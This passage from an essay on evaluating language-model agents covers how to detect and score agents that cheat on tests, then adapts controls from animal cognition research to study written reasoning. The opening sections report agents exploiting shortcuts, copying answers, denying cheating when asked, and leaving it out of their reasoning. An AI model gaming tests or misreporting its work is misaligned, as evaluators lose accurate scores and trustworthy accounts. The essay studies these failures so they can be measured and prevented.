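Replay causes problems when an agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. If the software returns an error, it penalises the agent for trying a different and possibly better approach. If the software returns the closest recorded result, it may give the agent information that its own search would not have found. Replay therefore favours models that work like the recorded one. It also repeats any leak in the recording for every model.

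Recorded results are more useful for testing whether an agent relied on a particular result. The tester can change tungsten's atomic number on the recorded page and see whether the answer changes to match. As with edits to a model's written steps, an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the agent may have corrected the error from memory. The tester also has to change every other recorded page that gives the number.

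### Reading transcripts

Reading transcripts doesn't change the agent's tools, so it can't accidentally reduce what the agent can do, but the reader can make mistakes. People read slowly, and a sample of transcripts may miss rare behaviour, so evaluators increasingly have language models read every transcript and people check what the models flag.

CAISI's first reviewers flagged too much, such as every internet search, so it narrowed the rules as people checked the results. It combined the judgements of several models and gave them the intended solution, which made them better at spotting shortcuts. Having the intended solution could also make a reviewer more likely to flag a legitimate solution nobody had thought of.

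CAISI told its reviewers whether each run had passed because the reviewers struggled to work this out themselves. Jain hid the result from Cursor's auditor. Hiding it keeps the auditor from being more suspicious of successful runs, but makes it harder to judge what happened.

Checking only flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. Wang and colleagues labelled one medical test fully by hand and found that their detector caught 83.3 per cent of leaked answers, with no false alarms. On a larger test they checked only the flagged cases. They found that 94.85 per cent of the flags were right, but could not tell how many leaks the detector had missed.

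Another way to check for missed cases is to plant shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds them to 89 command-line tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. Each detection is genuine, but the software detects only the planted kinds of shortcut, so the measured rate is a minimum. An agent may also use an obvious shortcut when it would not have searched for a hidden one.

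Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The models that AISI questioned didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no mention of the cheating either, so a reader has to look at the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

### How to score a run that cheated

An evaluator who finds a run in which the agent cheated can count it as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common.

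The choice can determine the main result. The non-profit evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long people take. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. R&D World gives the resulting estimates:

| Treatment of runs that cheated | Estimated time horizon |
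|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving out the runs widens the uncertainty because it also discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

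Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the goal is to measure how often the agent will finish a job within the rules. But the resulting score can understate the agent's ability, since Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks on which it copied the repair. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with solving problems when it may only have looked up the answers.

The best remedy is to close off the shortcut and run the test again. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 20 and cheats successfully on 30. Its score is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 71 per cent if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. If the agent then solves 18 of those 30 tasks with the shortcut closed, its score is 68 per cent. But the evaluator should rerun all 100 tasks, because some of the 50 apparently honest successes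 may involve undetected cheating.

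## Do methods made for animals carry over to language models?

Blocking the web to keep an agent away from an answer key serves the same purpose as hiding the questioner's face from Clever Hans. *Position* sets out five principles that model testers can borrow from animal research:

1. Think like an opponent of your own conclusion. List the other ways the subject could have passed, and run a control for each.
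2. Vary the materials, so that success can't depend on one set of items.
3. Study the pattern of failures as well as the score.
4. Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about the process behind it.
5. Meet the subject where it is. Nobody should judge a fish by whether it can ride a bicycle.

Varying the materials can take a lot of work. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques can judge how many items a picture contains. The monkeys could have relied on the total dark area instead or, when that was held constant, on the size of each item, so the experimenters used seven sets of pictures to rule out such cues. The number of training pictures matters too. In a study by Bodily and colleagues, pigeons memorised the answers to a matching task with 24 pictures, but learned the rule when there were up to 768.

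The principles can conflict. A control that blocks a shortcut may also remove something the subject needs to show the ability. The experiment in *Position* may be an example.

### GPT-4o and the order of seven words

The experiment tested transitive inference, such as working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. Animals take the test without words. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* describes a version in which an animal gets food for choosing a photo of hands over one of a classroom, the classroom over bushes, the bushes over a highway, and the highway over a sunset. The experimenter then offers two photos that have never appeared together. The most useful pair is the classroom and the highway, because each has been the right choice on some trials and the wrong one on others. The hands were always right and the sunset was always wrong, so pairs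 that include either one require no inference.

Rane and colleagues gave several versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Version | What the model had to go on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions such as "A or C?" | The relations, stated in words | 100% |
| Animals ranked by size | Six stated pairs, all true | 97% |
| Random strings | Six stated pairs of meaningless strings | 92% |
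| Animals ranked in reverse | Six stated pairs, all false | 78% |
| Trial and feedback | 60 choices marked correct or incorrect | 40% |

In the three middle versions, the prompt listed the neighbouring pairs from an order of seven items, using either "bigger than" or ">", and the experimenters asked about every possible pair. In the trial version, they gave GPT-4o two unrelated words, it chose one, and they told it whether it was right. They presented each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times, and GPT-4o learned them within three to five trials. When they then tested it on new pairs that excluded the first and last items, it did no better than chance. They concluded that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability to make transitive inferences.

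That conclusion depends partly on whether the model could write before choosing. The paper's description of its method does not mention any instruction to reason step by step or to avoid doing so. If GPT-4o always answered immediately, the scores measure inference done without writing, and the trial version just required more of it, because the model had to find the relevant results among 60 trials and link them. If it could write freely, 40 per cent is a more serious failure, because it could have listed the six results in order and read off the answer. If some prompts encouraged more writing than others, that may explain part of the drop from 97 to 40 per cent.

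### The same inference with and without written steps

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, deliberately varied how much a model could write before answering. They tested 22 openly available models on rankings of 11 people by height, giving the ten neighbouring pairs in scrambled order. In one condition, the model had to judge immediately whether one person was taller than another. In the others, it could write first, up to a limit that ranged from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

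Written steps improved accuracy, and in 18 of 19 models the amount of writing needed grew with the distance between the two people in the order. When the models had to answer immediately, most were less accurate on distant pairs, whereas animals find distant pairs easier. Russin and colleagues attribute the difference to strategy. A subject that has learned the whole order can compare two positions, and distant positions are easier to distinguish. A subject that links the pairs one at a time needs more links for a distant pair, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

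GPT-4o did better on distant pairs in every version with stated pairs, even with random strings. This looks like evidence that it wasn't linking the stated pairs, though the ends of the order could also explain it. A model can answer any pair with an end item from the fact that the first item never loses and the last never wins. Among seven items, two of the five pairs that are two places apart include an end item, while all the pairs five or six places apart do. Russin and colleagues left the end items out of their questions.

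Their results also suggest why the reversed animals were harder. They took real orders, such as countries by population, stated the comparisons either correctly or in reverse, and told the models to use only those comparisons. When the models answered directly, they were more accurate on the true order than on the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, apparently because their knowledge interfered with the reversed order. With written reasoning, accuracy on reversed orders rose in 98 of the 110. GPT-4o's 78 per cent may therefore reflect a tendency to answer from knowledge, which a few written steps might have overcome.

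More writing can lower accuracy on such tasks. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained models to judge logical statements, either with a written proof or with only the verdict, and tested them on statements that need longer proofs. Writing proofs helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but it lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 50 points on the set with the longest proofs. A similar reversal occurred on a simpler transitive inference task.

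### Learning the pairs or reading them

Russin and colleagues stated the relations in the prompt, so they did not repeat the trial-and-feedback version. That version may not require the same thing of a model as of a pigeon. A pigeon learns the pairs over many trials that change its brain, whereas GPT-4o read the 60 trials as text, with no change to its parameters.

This difference can decide the result. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in small transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs. When the order stayed fixed during training, the model stored it in its parameters and chose correctly between items it had never seen together. When each example had a new order in the prompt, the model learned to find the matching pair and copy its label, and it made no inferences about new pairs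 away from the ends of the order. GPT-4o may have done something similar, since copying earlier feedback is enough to pass the training trials.

Geerts and colleagues also point out that neighbouring pairs alone don't determine the answer to a new pair. In rock-paper-scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but scissors lose to rock. Choosing B over D therefore reveals what a subject assumes about the order, and a subject that can reason well might not assume any order. The words "bigger than" would determine the answer, but the trial version left them out to make the test less verbal. This removed the clearest sign that the items had an order.

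Changing a model's parameters more closely resembles animal training. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on neighbouring pairs from a nine-item order generally beat chance on new pairs, including pairs without the first or last item. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) found that small transformers trained this way were more confident about pairs further apart in the order, as animals are.

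None of this shows what GPT-4o would have done after such training, but it makes the 40 per cent weak evidence of a missing ability. A better test would repeat the trial version on a current model, with and without written steps, and with and without a sentence saying that the words have an order. Even then, passing wouldn't prove that the model was reasoning. Allen (2006) describes a dispute over whether animals that pass are reasoning or have only formed associations. For example, an animal might come to prefer B because it appeared beside A, which always wins.

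### Rodent tasks in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine laboratory tasks for rodents into grids of text characters. The model can step forward, turn left or right, or stay put. It is told to maximise reward and has to discover how. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, the best open model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) 68.0 per cent, and an agent that moved at random 38.0 per cent. Bugaud estimates from published learning curves that rodents succeed 78.9 per cent of the time.

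The scoring favours the models. Each model attempted every task in three displays, and only its score on the best display counted. With ten trials per display, as the newest models had, a model whose true success rate is 80 per cent in every display would average about 90 per cent under this rule, so Opus 4.7's lead over rodents may not be real.

Bugaud also reports that written reasoning lowered Qwen's success rate from 46.7 to 31.9 per cent, but the evidence for this is poor. Each figure comes from a separate run with 15 trials per task, and four runs with apparently the same default settings scored 31.1, 41.5, 45.9 and 46.7 per cent, a range that includes the score with written reasoning. The harm from a longer history is more believable. Success fell steadily from 57.0 to 26.7 per cent as the number of past observations in the prompt rose from one to ten, although this result also comes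 from one small model.

Even in the default condition, the model could keep up to 500 characters of notes. A rat in the radial arm maze must remember which arms it has visited, but a model can write them down. Opus 4.7 solved this maze every time, which is evidence about the model with its notes. GPT-4.1 never solved it, but it mostly chose to stay put, so its score of zero may reflect a default response rather than poor memory.

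The Morris water maze tests whether a rodent can remember where a hidden platform is. The text version no longer tests memory, because a symbol marks the platform and a simple route-finding program reaches it every time.

### Objections to borrowing from animal research

Language models are trained on text about these experiments, so a model may recognise a task and reproduce the published result. New items only partly solve this, because the model may still recognise the design. Recognising a task doesn't guarantee success, though. *Position* notes that models can explain transitive inference persuasively, yet GPT-4o failed the trial version. Where recognition might help, a tester can change the rule so that the textbook answer is wrong, for example by rewarding the lever that a rat in the original experiment learned to avoid.

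Critics may also say that text is a model's native medium, so methods for subjects without language have little to offer. *Position* replies that these methods already work across very different species, and that tasks with few words can separate understanding from fluent talk. This is convincing for controls, which change one thing at a time whatever the subject. It is less convincing for the tasks themselves, because taking words out of a test for a language model can add an auxiliary demand, as taking out "bigger than" may have done.

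Language models have no body or hunger, which matters for some tasks and not others. A rat may fail because it is full or frightened, and a model tester need not rule this out. But training can give a model tendencies that also cause failures. Most of the newest models in *CheeseBench* succeeded on only 10 to 40 per cent of trials in a shock-avoidance task where an older open model reached 95 per cent, and Bugaud suggests that the newer models were too cautious about acting early. Tests of preference carry over worst, because a model told to maximise a number is following an instruction, whereas a rat that lingers where it once received food or a drug is showing what it wants.

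### What only model testers can do

An animal researcher can never run the same trial twice, but a language model with the same parameters, text and random numbers should give the same reply. If the reply changes, the cause is whatever the tester altered. This works best on a copy the tester controls, because a company can change its service without notice.

Testers can also start a new conversation, which erases what a model learned during a test and leaves only what it learned in training. This lets them give identical copies of a model different histories and compare them, whereas Blough could not return a pigeon to its first day and introduce the delays in a different order.

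They can edit the subject's behaviour, too, as when they replace a written 74 with 73.

Finally, researchers can change a language model's internal states more precisely than surgery or drugs can change an animal's. In Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues erased the part of the activations that encoded the ranking of US states by population. Direct answers about the states got worse, but answers after written reasoning did not. When they switched off 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, answers after written reasoning got worse but direct answers did not.

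These interventions need their own controls. Surgeons studying brain damage perform a sham operation on some animals, opening and closing the skull without harming the brain. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes similar checks for swapped activations. One puts the model's own activations back unchanged, which should have no effect, and another makes a random change of the same size. For written steps, the harmless edit in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* serves the same purpose.

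| Control for animals | Counterpart for models | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the experimenter's signals | Remove hints from the prompt and block answers on the web | Does nothing about text the model writes itself |
| Reveal the choices only after the delay | Let the model write first, then show the question | The model can take notes on everything it might need |
| Stop the animal's routine | Direct-answer condition | Also removes computation, and some models reason anyway |
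| Fill the delay with another task | Filler tokens | May add computation or disrupt the reply |
| Leave out the sample | Show the answer options without the question | The model may guess from general knowledge |
| Use new stimuli | Use invented names and facts | The design may still be familiar |
| Balance left and right | Put the correct answer in each position equally often | A default response can still hide ability |
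| Sham operation | Harmless rewording, or a random change to activations | The rewording may remove something useful, such as expressions of doubt |
| Damage or drug part of the brain | Erase or switch off part of the network | Needs internal access and may damage other abilities |
| Yoked control | Give the model's steps to a second model | The second model may copy a stated answer, or be unable to use the steps |

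Showing the question last corresponds to Blough's matching task and the touchscreen task with many possible squares. A tester could give a model eight invented facts, let it write, and only then ask about one of them. Unlike a pigeon, the model can copy out all eight facts, so the tester also has to limit the length of the model's notes.

### Giving one model's steps to another

A yoked control pairs two animals. Suppose one pigeon earns food by pecking, and a second pigeon gets the same amount at the same times whether or not it pecks. If only the first pigeon keeps pecking, the food alone can't explain the difference.

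With language models, the written steps take the place of the food. One model writes the steps, and a second model receives them with the question and has to answer immediately. If the second model gets questions right that it gets wrong without the steps, the text probably contains what the answer requires. The second model has to be different from the first because a fresh copy of the first, given the same text in the same place, would only repeat the first model's computation.

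Researchers have already published experiments of this kind, though mostly to find out whether reasoning can be reused. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) swapped reasoning steps among five models on 100 medical calculations, after removing any stated answers. Sharing steps raised agreement between models from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent, including some agreement on wrong answers. The receiving models were clearly using the text, which raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. OpenThinker-7B got 18 per cent right with no steps, 24 per cent with its own and 44 per cent with those of GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 45 per cent with no steps to 24 per cent with those of a much smaller model.

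Removing the stated answer is essential. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of another model's steps. On competition mathematics, when the receiving model had to answer at once, 94.5 per cent of its first successes came only after the correct answer appeared in the text. When it could continue the reasoning, 88 per cent came before that point. A tester who lets the receiving model continue the reasoning is therefore also measuring that model's ability to finish the problem.

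The choice of second model also matters. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) paired four senders with seven receivers. On school arithmetic, the senders' steps corrected an average of 73 per cent of the receivers' wrong answers, while steps with a planted mistake made 49 per cent of their right answers wrong. The benefit depended mainly on the receiver and the harm mainly on the sender. *CoT-X* (2025) reports that steps transfer better between models of the same family.

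### Five conditions in one experiment

Suppose a tester has 200 questions that each require several steps and are almost impossible to guess. Model A answers them under four conditions: writing freely, answering at once, after filler tokens, and after steps from another problem. In the fifth condition, model B gets A's own steps, without the final answer, and must answer at once. The filler and the borrowed steps are as long as A's own. Model B scores 30 per cent by itself, and also 30 per cent with steps from another problem. Each column of this table shows one possible outcome, and all the numbers are invented:

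| Condition | Content helps | Extra computation helps | Steps only accompany | Steps interfere | Only A can use the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes freely | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| A answers at once | 40% | 40% | 88% | 85% | 40% |
| A after filler | 42% | 84% | 87% | 84% | 43% |
| A after steps from another problem | 38% | 80% | 86% | 82% | 39% |
| B with A's steps | 81% | 33% | 80% | 52% | 34% |

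When the content helps, model A needs its own steps, and other text of the same length is not enough. A test with filler alone could not establish this, because written reasoning also allows a longer chain of computation than filler does. But model B scored 81 per cent while answering at once, so the text itself must contain most of what the answer requires.

When extra computation helps, A does nearly as well after filler or unrelated steps as after its own steps. A's steps also help B little, which suggests that the computation took place in A's activations rather than in the written steps.

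If A's answer doesn't depend on its written steps, A scores about the same in every condition. B still gains 50 points, because A's steps contain a good solution even though A didn't need them. The tester therefore can't conclude from the yoked condition alone that A used its steps, and still has to edit them.

If the steps interfere, A does better without them, and the free-writing score understates its ability.

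The last column is the hardest to interpret. A's notes may make sense only to A, A may need the longer chain of computation that writing allows, or B may be too weak to follow them. Trying a stronger second model, or one from the same family, would help rule out a weak B.

Results from models trained on steps from another problem need careful interpretation. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems paired with steps from unrelated ones. The models never wrote a valid solution, but they got 82 per cent of answers right on problems of the lengths seen in training. Most of those correct answers were on short problems, which may not need written steps. On problems with 15 operations, the models got about 20 per cent right, close to the 15 per cent they would have scored by always answering zero, while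 a model trained on correct steps got 99 per cent. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a model trained on steps from other mazes scored 95.4 per cent on one set of mazes, compared with 62.1 per cent for a model trained on the correct steps.

Both studies swapped the steps during training, so their models could learn to ignore the content or to use the space for something else. An ordinary model given unrelated steps only at test time may try to follow them. If it scores much lower with unrelated steps than with filler, the steps probably misled it, and the filler score is the better measure of the extra length's effect.
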